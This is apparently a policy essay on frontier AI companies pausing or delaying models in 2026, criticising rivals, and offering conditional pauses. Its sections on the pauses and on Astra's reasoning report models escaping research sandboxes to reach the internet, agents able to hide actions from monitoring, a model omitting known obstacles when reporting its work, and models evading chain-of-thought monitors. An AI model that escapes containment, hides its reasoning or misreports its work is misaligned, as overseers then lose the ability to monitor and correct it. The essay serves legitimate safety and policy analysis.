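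A company whose rival has just released a stronger model is the follower, at least for that generation. The first dangerous model is already out, so holding back can only avoid adding a second. If the company has a better model it has not released, it may still lead the next generation, and holding back then could do more good.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

| Restraint | Trigger | Length | Known cost | What rivals did meanwhile |
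|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Claude Mythos Preview, April | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About two months until Anthropic introduced Fable 5 for general use | Sales to ordinary customers; no figure | OpenAI released GPT-5.5, about as strong on AISI's expert cyber tasks |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run | "Great cost and delays"; no figure | Anthropic also paused some training |
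| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra, August | Early evidence of Critical cyber capability | 27 days from the announcement to the first release | No figure | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | Came after incidents in its own cyber tests | Several weeks | No figure | OpenAI also paused some training |
| Meta delays a Muse model, announced by September | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | Unclear without dates |
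| OpenAI pauses training again, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | A competitive disadvantage; no figure | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within its instructions | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | A planned October launch | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and took the lead on Epoch's index |
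| Anthropic delays training and pauses general releases, November | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks for the training | Costly, according to its chief executive, though its shares rose | Too recent to tell |

OpenAI had two separate reasons to slow down in August. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its frontier models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. On August 7, it also said that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the attack, and that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. Anthropic had acted on similar concerns in April, but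 by restricting who could use a finished model.

Anthropic initially argued that it didn't need to pause as OpenAI had, because its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published on August 19. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

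Much less is known about Meta's delay. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited it in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. Outsiders can't tell whether the product was delayed for safety or was just late, because they don't have a date, a test result or a description of what Meta changed.

OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so it began around September 20, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The company therefore launched new products while it had stopped training its strongest models. Those decisions are consistent if the danger lay in the training environment, but customers would hardly have noticed the pause.

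Since October, OpenAI has resumed training and releasing frontier models. It has trained them without internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, and began offering a version of Sol for everyday conversation six days later. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) noted that, as of November 24, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases. Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models on November 30.

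No company in the table says it held back because a rival had released a stronger and less safe model. An incident creates different incentives from a rival's release. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's customers, staff and regulators all had reason to want it to slow down, and carrying on risked a repeat. When a rival releases a better model, many of the same people want the company to hurry. The 2026 cases are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would hold back while a careless competitor took its customers. They are better evidence of what a company can get done during a pause and whether it can sustain one.

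### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI's first pause wasn't long enough to solve the problem that caused it. The company isolated risky work from the internet, extended its monitoring and strengthened alignment training. Then in September a research model used a configuration error to get online and reach an outside chatbot.

During the second pause, OpenAI searched more thoroughly for weaknesses. After the Hugging Face attack, it had left its research systems connected to the internet through a few services, such as logging and authentication. It now had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. The agents moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to keep them apart.

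Other companies benefited too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying bug in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

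These are substantial results for 11 days, and they support the argument that a short pause gives a company time for useful safety work. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. On October 22 METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

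It is harder to tell whether the time made the models better aligned. OpenAI says it strengthened alignment training and raised its thresholds after the attack. At Astra's launch, it reported a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation of attacks on outside software.

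After an incident, a developer tends to focus on the failure it has just seen. A few weeks may be enough to train most of that failure out of a model, but are less likely to be enough to find the model's other flaws.

GPT-6.1 Astra should be the best case for delay, because OpenAI withheld a model that failed its own standards. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model fell slightly short on safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it told users what work it had done.

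According to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at hiding misbehaviour from monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that it was easier to jailbreak and adjusted what it would refuse, which Zvi says only partly solved the problem.

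The delay may still have been worthwhile if GPT-6.1 was much worse than either of the other two. In that case, OpenAI spared its customers a bad model and spent seven weeks getting back to roughly where it had been. Zvi, however, expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

### Whether a company can afford it

OpenAI says its summer security work brought great cost and delays to its research, but it hasn't given a figure. Its market position suggests it could bear the cost. Astra led Epoch's index for about two months despite the August slowdown. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 and so gave up a chance to extend that lead. Anthropic then went ahead, but GPT-6.2 drew about level soon after. Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

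In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that OpenAI's restraint would survive commercial pressure. Astra did come out less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown. But OpenAI then paused training again and dropped a planned launch, so the pressure didn't stop it from holding back twice more.

This is less reassuring for a company that is already behind. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which still led Epoch's index, and few business customers switch suppliers in any given year. A company that withheld a new model while trailing a much stronger rival would have less to offer its customers while they waited.

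The pauses were also short. An 11-day interruption is small compared with the months it takes to develop a frontier model, and some of the lost time may overlap with other work. Nobody has tested what happens to a leading developer that stops for a year.

Anthropic's six-week training delay comes closest to a test of restraint without a recent disaster. The company said it made the decision independently of any security incident, according to the Greek site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic was at or near the front when it announced the delay, so its restraint was more like a leader's than a follower's. Six weeks is slightly less than the median lead on Epoch's index. If Anthropic's next model would have been the first to reach some dangerous capability, the delay could postpone that capability by up to six weeks. But outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Google already has a model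 as strong.

Critics of holding back alone also argue that a company loses influence when it stops. OpenAI's experience so far gives this argument little support. Its call for common standards is probably more credible because it paused at its own expense. But OpenAI never fell far behind, and the critics are mainly worried about companies that do.

### Two older cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

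In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model about the same size as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet released. They trained it with computing power they valued at roughly $50,000. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

GPT-2's critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and they can reasonably point to the students' model as evidence. If text of this quality had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, some of the harm should have appeared after August, whatever OpenAI did with its own version. OpenAI could answer that it never claimed to be certain, and that it used the nine months to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text. A delay can be a sensible precaution even if the danger turns out to be small, but people then take the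 next warning less seriously.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, in 2020. It sold access through its own service, which let it monitor customers and cut them off. This was safer in some ways and much better for business, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from caution.

Anthropic's early restraint was less visible. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to respond. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023 because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

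If releasing Claude would have set off the same rush, holding it back delayed that rush by a few months. But Anthropic gave up the chance to have the first famous chatbot. This hurt Anthropic commercially but did not ruin it, since Menlo Ventures estimated three years later that it had the largest share of business use. Few people outside the company knew about the decision in 2022, so it could hardly have encouraged competitors to do the same. A company that wants others to follow its example has to tell them about it while they can still do so.

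### Whether rivals fill the gap

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was public from the start, and it gave the organisations with access time to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as capable. But OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4% of AISI's expert cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had filters against misuse, so its public release didn't give attackers all the capability AISI had measured. Still, Anthropic's restriction could no longer prevent the public release of a model with that level of skill.

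The common claim that rivals will "fill the gap" if a careful company holds back can mean two things. Rivals may arrive when they would have anyway, in which case restraint does some good until they do. Or the company's restraint may lead them to speed up, or let them win customers and money that help them build the next dangerous model sooner. Restraint could increase the total danger only in the second case.

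The cases mostly fit the first meaning. The Brown students are a partial exception because they copied GPT-2 in response to OpenAI withholding it, though OpenAI published the full model three months later anyway. OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in the few weeks after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and Anthropic can't have developed Opus 5.5 in the two days between the start of OpenAI's September pause and the model's launch. A longer pause would give rivals more time to hire the company's staff and take over its contracts, but none of these episodes lasted long enough to show that.

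There is equally little evidence that rivals slow down because one company does. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the summer, but both had just had incidents, so each had its own reason to pause. OpenAI decided to sell GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers, an approach similar to Anthropic's with Mythos Preview, but it had started vetting security customers in February, two months before Mythos Preview appeared. If rivals slow down in response, as they sometimes do in Gan's race model, one company's restraint could achieve more.

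### When a follower should hold back

A company that has just fallen behind should pay more attention to its own model's test results than to the rival's release. If its next model is badly aligned, the company has good reason to wait, whatever the rival has done. If the model passes demanding tests and has strong filters, waiting will do little to stop attackers and may leave customers with a worse product. If only a few of the model's abilities are dangerous, such as hacking, the company can limit access to those and sell the rest.

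The developer should also decide beforehand what would end the delay. OpenAI ended its first pause before it had dealt with all the ways out of its research systems, and ended its second after attacking those systems and fixing the weaknesses it found. A fixed date is easier to explain to investors, but the model may be no safer when the date arrives.

A developer that withholds a model would make it easier for other companies to do the same by publishing its test results. OpenAI said in general terms why it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not say how often the model exceeded its instructions or what rate would have been acceptable. A competitor that wanted to apply the same standard would not know when to withhold its own model.

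## Criticising the rival in public

A company can criticise a careless rival whether it matches the rival's model or holds back its own. Criticism costs far less than a training run or a delayed launch, so people reasonably wonder whether the critic means it. The critic also has to persuade the rival, or someone who can put pressure on the rival, because it can't fix the rival's model itself.

### Forms of criticism

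| Form | Who has to act on it | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test results on the rival's model | The rival's engineers, and buyers comparing models | A safer model, or fewer customers for it |
| A company statement | Customers, investors and journalists | Different buying decisions |
| Remarks by individual staff | Other researchers, including the rival's own | A change in what the industry accepts as normal |
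| Testimony or written advice to a government | Lawmakers and officials | New rules, either for everyone or for particular companies |

Publishing test results helps the rival most, because its engineers can reproduce the failure and fix it. A company statement reaches more people but looks like marketing. Individual researchers can respond to a launch within hours and often know the subject well, though readers can't tell whether they speak for their employer. Advising lawmakers is slow, but it is the only form of criticism that can lead to binding rules for a rival that doesn't care about its reputation. It also lets the critic ask for rules that would hurt the rival more than the critic's own company.

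### Grok 4 and the missing system card

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, two of the best-known critics worked for its competitors. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's lack of safety reporting "reckless", according to Fortune (2025). Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's behaviour "completely irresponsible". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes him as saying he hadn't wanted to comment because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition".

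Barak complained that xAI had published nothing about safety tests or dangerous capabilities, and contrasted the company with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training.

Anyone could check Barak and Marks's claim that the report was missing. Barak's doubts about safety training were closer to a guess, and an adviser to xAI soon said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. The complaint was also awkward coming from OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 without a system card three months earlier.

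xAI published its model card about six weeks later, so the critics got the document they wanted. They may have helped to bring this about, but xAI had other reasons to publish. It had promised a safety framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI began to apply on August 2, 2025.

xAI released its Risk Management Framework around the same time. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the framework does very little to reduce risk and suggests that xAI isn't thinking seriously about catastrophes. A comment under the post adds that a model's tendency to lie under pressure, which one of the disputed tests tries to measure, has almost nothing to do with misalignment risk.

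A year later, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade in its safety index and ranked it seventh, down from fourth. The critics' employers scored higher, with a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Public criticism may have helped get xAI to publish a report, but there is little sign that it made the company a leader in safety.

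### The dispute over Astra's reasoning

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and other AI models can read these steps for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra used "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its work before it writes anything.

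A language model processes text through a stack of layers. With recurrent depth, the data passes through some of the layers more than once. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times, so the data goes through eight layers instead of four. If a harmful plan takes more steps than a model can do internally, the model has to write part of the plan down, where a monitor may catch it. Recurrent depth lets the model do more steps internally, so a monitor is less likely to see the plan.

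Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew. Rediff's version omits "could be". Greenblatt had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. He asked OpenAI to publish more about the design and let outsiders assess its effect on monitoring.

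Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. According to *Traceability of AI thought processes*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said he didn't know whether Astra's reasoning would be much harder to monitor, but he feared what would happen if OpenAI greatly increased the number of loops.

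None of these critics worked for a rival developer. Three of them run non-profits: Adler runs Guidelight AI Standards, Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale. Such groups can gain attention and donations by raising an alarm, but they don't pick up customers who leave OpenAI.

Some critics had something to sell. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes a co-founder of Manifold Security as saying that Astra hides its reasoning in most tested cases. This seems to misread an OpenAI result, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, that Astra altered its reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. Astra's ability to change its reasoning on instruction doesn't necessarily mean that it hides its reasoning without being told to.

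OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed "confused reporting". He said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI had worked to preserve this kind of monitoring since its first reasoning models. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI also told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was not by design.

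Astral Codex Ten says the comparison with GPT-4 matters because ordinary layers, which developers have been adding for years, also let a model think more before it writes. If Astra's loops add no more depth than a larger conventional model would have, they needn't be more worrying. The independent researcher Sebastian Raschka also thought people were making too much of the technique. The small model Nanbeige4.2-3B already ran its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44.

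This answers the claim that looping is dangerous in itself, but not the fear that OpenAI or others will use many more loops. It also does not show that Astra is easy to monitor. On one test Astra altered its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful attacks in simulations contained no written reasoning.

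The critics were right to worry about monitoring, but they may have blamed the wrong cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026), published by OpenAI researchers in November, found that some architectural changes do improve a model's ability to reason without writing. But it linked greater control over written reasoning, the ability that rose sharply in Astra, to reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

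OpenAI therefore gave the public more information, but it did the study itself, whereas Greenblatt had requested an independent assessment. OpenAI also released Astra as planned. At the launch, Pachocki promised to "withhold scaling" if monitoring became too unreliable, but he did not say publicly how unreliable it would have to be. After GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring even better in some tests, Zvi doubted that OpenAI had any plan to fix the problem.

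The critics could at least appeal to a standard that OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, had endorsed. He and researchers from Redwood had helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice, that report goes to the EU's AI Office.

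A competitor would have found it harder to make the same complaint, because it would have had to reveal how much hidden reasoning its own models could do. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way for every company to report this, building on a measure from Google DeepMind researchers of how long a chain of steps a model can complete without writing anything readable. If Google published the figure for Gemini, it could fairly ask OpenAI to publish Astra's.

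### Warnings about Chinese open-weight models

American developers have criticised Chinese models since DeepSeek became a serious competitor in early 2025. That February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding rare information about biological weapons. He also said he didn't think such models were dangerous in this way yet. He gave no details of the test, so outsiders couldn't check the result.

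In March 2025, OpenAI went further, describing DeepSeek as "state-controlled" in written advice to the US government and recommending a ban on Chinese-produced models in some circumstances. DeepSeek offered a cheap alternative to OpenAI's products, so a ban would have helped OpenAI whether or not DeepSeek was dangerous.

These companies' commercial interest grew as Chinese models improved. By November 2026, Tom's Hardware had noted that the big American developers were warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their advantage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that embracing open-weight models is helping China close the gap with the United States.

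A developer's warning about a rival can be true even if it serves the developer's own interests. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak in September 2025, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI is part of the US government and may not be impartial, but SaferAI's later results for GLM-5.2 also suggest weak safeguards. The critics were therefore right that some Chinese models have this problem.

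Critics' commercial interests matter more when they propose a remedy. If the concern is that nobody can recall open weights, a rule should also cover American open-weight models, including those OpenAI released in August 2025. A ban on Chinese models alone would remove OpenAI's competitors and leave its own open models in place. National security might justify treating Chinese models differently, but that would be a separate argument from the one about weak refusals.

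According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, Amodei proposed in September 2026 to tighten controls on exports of AI chips and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures could help American companies to slow down without losing their lead over China. They would also protect Anthropic's revenue, but that financial interest isn't evidence of whether he is right.

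Closed American models can also be misused. In an article on the risks of open-weight models, CBS News reported that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. A developer that warns about Chinese models should say how its own models perform on the same test.

### How much a complaint should change people's minds

A rival's complaint is weak evidence even when the rival is honest, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new models are unsafe, so a buyer initially gives any one model a 30% chance of being unsafe. If a competitor complains about 90% of the unsafe models and 60% of the safe ones, it complains about 270 unsafe models and 420 safe ones. Only 270 of its 690 complaints concern an unsafe model, so a complaint raises the buyer's estimate from 30% to 39%.

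Suppose the competitor publishes a test that anyone can repeat, and that 240 of 300 unsafe models (80%) and 70 of 700 safe ones (10%) fail it. A failure then raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe to 77%. It doesn't matter who ran the test as long as others get the same result.

The number of tests the competitor ran does matter. Suppose it runs five tests of this quality, whose errors are independent, and publishes only one that the model fails. Nearly all the unsafe models will fail at least one test, but so will about 41% of the safe ones, or 287 models. If the buyer knows the competitor works this way, the published failure should raise the estimate only to about 51%. Each test may be reproducible, so repeating the published one wouldn't reveal the selective reporting.

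A complaint is also stronger evidence when it goes against the critic's interests. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he left Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He wasn't promoting either company's product. His post had more than 170 million views by the time Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote about it, but President Trump dismissed the warnings that followed.

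### How to criticise fairly

A company that finds a serious fault in a rival's model should normally tell the rival first, with enough detail to reproduce the fault and a date when the company will publish it. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to repair a flaw, but that is longer than most models stay at the top of Epoch's index. A few weeks may be enough for a rival to improve a filter on a model it hosts. If the model is open-weight, the rival can fix only the next version.

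The critic doesn't need to wait before pointing out that a system card is missing, because this gives attackers nothing to use.

When the company publishes test results, it should describe the settings, the number of runs, the scoring and every test it tried, including those the rival's model passed. It should also run the same tests on its own best model and publish the results even if that model does worse. Anthropic made its 2025 criticism of GPT-4o more believable by also praising o3.

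The company should state its commercial interest, as Barak did. This reminds readers to look for confirmation of the criticism from someone who isn't competing for the same customers.

Publishing some details, such as the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, would help attackers. Withholding them makes the test harder to reproduce, which weakens the evidence. The critic can mostly solve this by giving the full test to AISI, CAISI or a non-profit evaluator, which can keep the prompts private and announce whether it got the same result.

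### Legal limits

In the United States, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor for false or misleading factual claims about the company's products in commercial advertising or promotion. An executive who tells customers that a rival's model "has no protection against bioweapons requests" is making a claim that a court can check, while calling the rival "reckless" is closer to giving an opinion. A researcher's personal post is less likely to count as advertising than a sales presentation, but that could change if the researcher's company uses the post in its marketing.

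Publishing the methods can help in court as well as with readers. *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013) concerned a journal article comparing two lung treatments for premature babies. A company behind one of the treatments had sponsored the research, and the maker of the other sued. A federal appeals court rejected the false-advertising claim because it treated conclusions on a disputed scientific question more like opinions, provided that the authors described their data and methods accurately. A company that invented its data couldn't rely on this ruling, and a marketing page may not have the same protection as a journal article.

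State laws against product disparagement also cover false statements that damage a competitor's sales. The plaintiff usually has to show a financial loss and that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. European law on comparative advertising is stricter in some ways, because it requires advertisers to compare relevant features that people can verify and forbids them from denigrating a competitor. American courts generally give people more freedom when they petition the government, though lying to Congress can be a crime.

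The terms of service may cause trouble before any of these laws do. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their services to build competing models. A safety test that sends a rival's model thousands of prompts and saves the answers can look like distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation in GPT-6.2. A tester should therefore get written permission or use an independent evaluator. An open-weight model is easier to test because its developer can't close the tester's account.

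### Retaliation and lost cooperation

A rival can respond to criticism by cutting off the critic's access to its models. A dispute in August 2025 showed how easily a developer can shut out a competitor, though it wasn't about criticism. Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic objected to how OpenAI's engineers were using its coding tools, and said OpenAI could still have access for safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. The two companies still published their joint safety tests later that month.

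Public criticism is riskier for a company that depends on the rival's help. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed their filters for each other's testers, but a developer is unlikely to do this for a competitor it expects to embarrass it. Companies also need to warn each other about attacks that affect them all. To preserve these arrangements, a company might reasonably keep quiet about a minor fault, but not about one that puts many people in danger.

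The rival may also test the critic's models and publish the results. This would be unpleasant for the critic but often good for everyone else, because both companies would face a tester with a strong reason to find faults. The testing would do harm if the companies started publishing only each other's worst results, because readers would learn to ignore all of them.

### When silence looks like approval

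People also draw conclusions from a company's silence if they expect it to complain. In the invented example, the competitor says nothing about 30 unsafe models and 280 safe ones. A buyer who hears no complaint should therefore lower their estimate of the risk from 30% to about 10%, a bigger change than a complaint would cause. A company known for criticising everyone can badly mislead people if it keeps quiet about a dangerous model.

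If the company never comments on competitors, buyers can't infer anything from its silence, and their estimate stays at 30%. Such a policy would also avoid the suspicion that the company attacks only the rivals that threaten its sales. But if the company finds a serious fault in a rival's model, the public may not learn about it until after an accident months later.

A company can privately tell a rival or a government agency about a fault, which may be the best choice while the rival is fixing it. If the rival does nothing, staying quiet becomes harder to defend. The company's employees may know about the fault, and some will wonder whether the company is staying quiet to protect a business relationship.

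The company could promise in advance to run the same tests on every leading model, including its own, and to publish the results on a regular schedule. It would then not have to explain its silence. It would have less freedom to single out a competitor in the week of a launch, and buyers would have more reason to believe the results.

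## Holding back on condition that rivals do

A developer may accept public criticism and still refuse to slow down, because it expects the critic to take its customers. The critic can address that fear with a conditional offer to stop at a certain point if named competitors stop there too. If they don't, it carries on. This differs from holding back alone, which a company does whatever its rivals do, and from matching a rival, which means building the stronger model without first asking for mutual restraint.

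If every company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, nobody stops. One of them can break the deadlock by pausing first for a fixed period, such as 30 days, and extending the pause only if the others join, so that it loses no more than 30 days if they refuse.

### What the offer has to specify

| Term | Invented example | Risk if the term is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model succeeds in half its attempts at a set network attack, with its filters off | Each company decides that its own model hasn't reached the limit |
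| Members | The three companies with the most capable models | Nobody knows whose refusal would end the deal |
| Evidence | Outside evaluators at each company confirm that no larger training run has started | Members have to rely on one another's announcements |
| Detection | Evaluators report a suspected breach within seven days | A cheat builds a lead before anyone responds |
| End | After 90 days, or earlier if every member passes an agreed safety test | Each company leaves when it likes |

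Who benefits from a pause depends on what triggers it. A freeze at today's capabilities suits the leader, because it keeps everyone else behind. A company whose rival has just overtaken it would do better with a ceiling, a level of capability that nobody may pass without agreed protections, because it could still catch up. The leader may reject that offer, since it is closest to the ceiling and would have to stop first.

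The companies also have to agree on whether they are restricting release or development. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An agreement to restrict release would be easy to check, since anyone can see whether a company has released a model. But it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because unreleased models carried it out.

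An offer to hold back may never take effect if it depends on too many rivals joining. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises an Anthropic pledge from June 2026 that applied only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If five rivals each have an 80% chance of joining and decide independently, the chance that all five join is 33%. If the offer requires only the two closest competitors to join, the chance is 64%, though an outsider could more easily overtake the group.

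The time it takes to detect a breach limits how much a cheat can gain. With checks every three months, a company could train in secret for nearly three months, which is longer than most models stay at the top of Epoch's index. More frequent checks produce more false alarms, though. If evaluators check four companies every month and wrongly report a breach 2% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 62%. The agreement could then collapse without anyone having cheated. Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rate to confirm each breach would cut the chance to about 2%.

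Even a real breach needn't end the agreement. The other members could resume only as much work as the violator had done, and stop again if the violator stopped.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists a joint pause as one way developers could cooperate, and cites "coordinated pausing", a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under that proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, who pause similar work until agreed precautions are in place. Because a test result triggers the pause, no company has to accuse another of being careless.

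### From Davos to "pacing the frontier"

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if everyone joined, but neither said what would trigger it, who would have to join or how compliance would be checked. They were stating a preference rather than making an offer. Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei as adding that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

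By November Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone really did pause. Zvi wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. At Davos, Amodei may have meant only a slowdown, which he still supports.

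The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, between those two statements. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. They wanted the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast frontier AI advances, which suggests that they didn't think adequate methods existed yet.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He proposes three steps:

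1. Each frontier company admits embedded outside evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step is the closest to a conditional agreement between companies, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei did want companies to start on voluntary standards before any law passed, because legislation is slow.

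Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply fully endorses the plan. Giving outside evaluators more access to OpenAI's work would make a later agreement easier to check, but OpenAI hadn't agreed to slow down if Anthropic did.

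Anthropic's safety policy includes a written promise to match its competitors' precautions if all of them are careful enough, but that promise doesn't apply when a rival fails to meet that condition.

### The White House Accord

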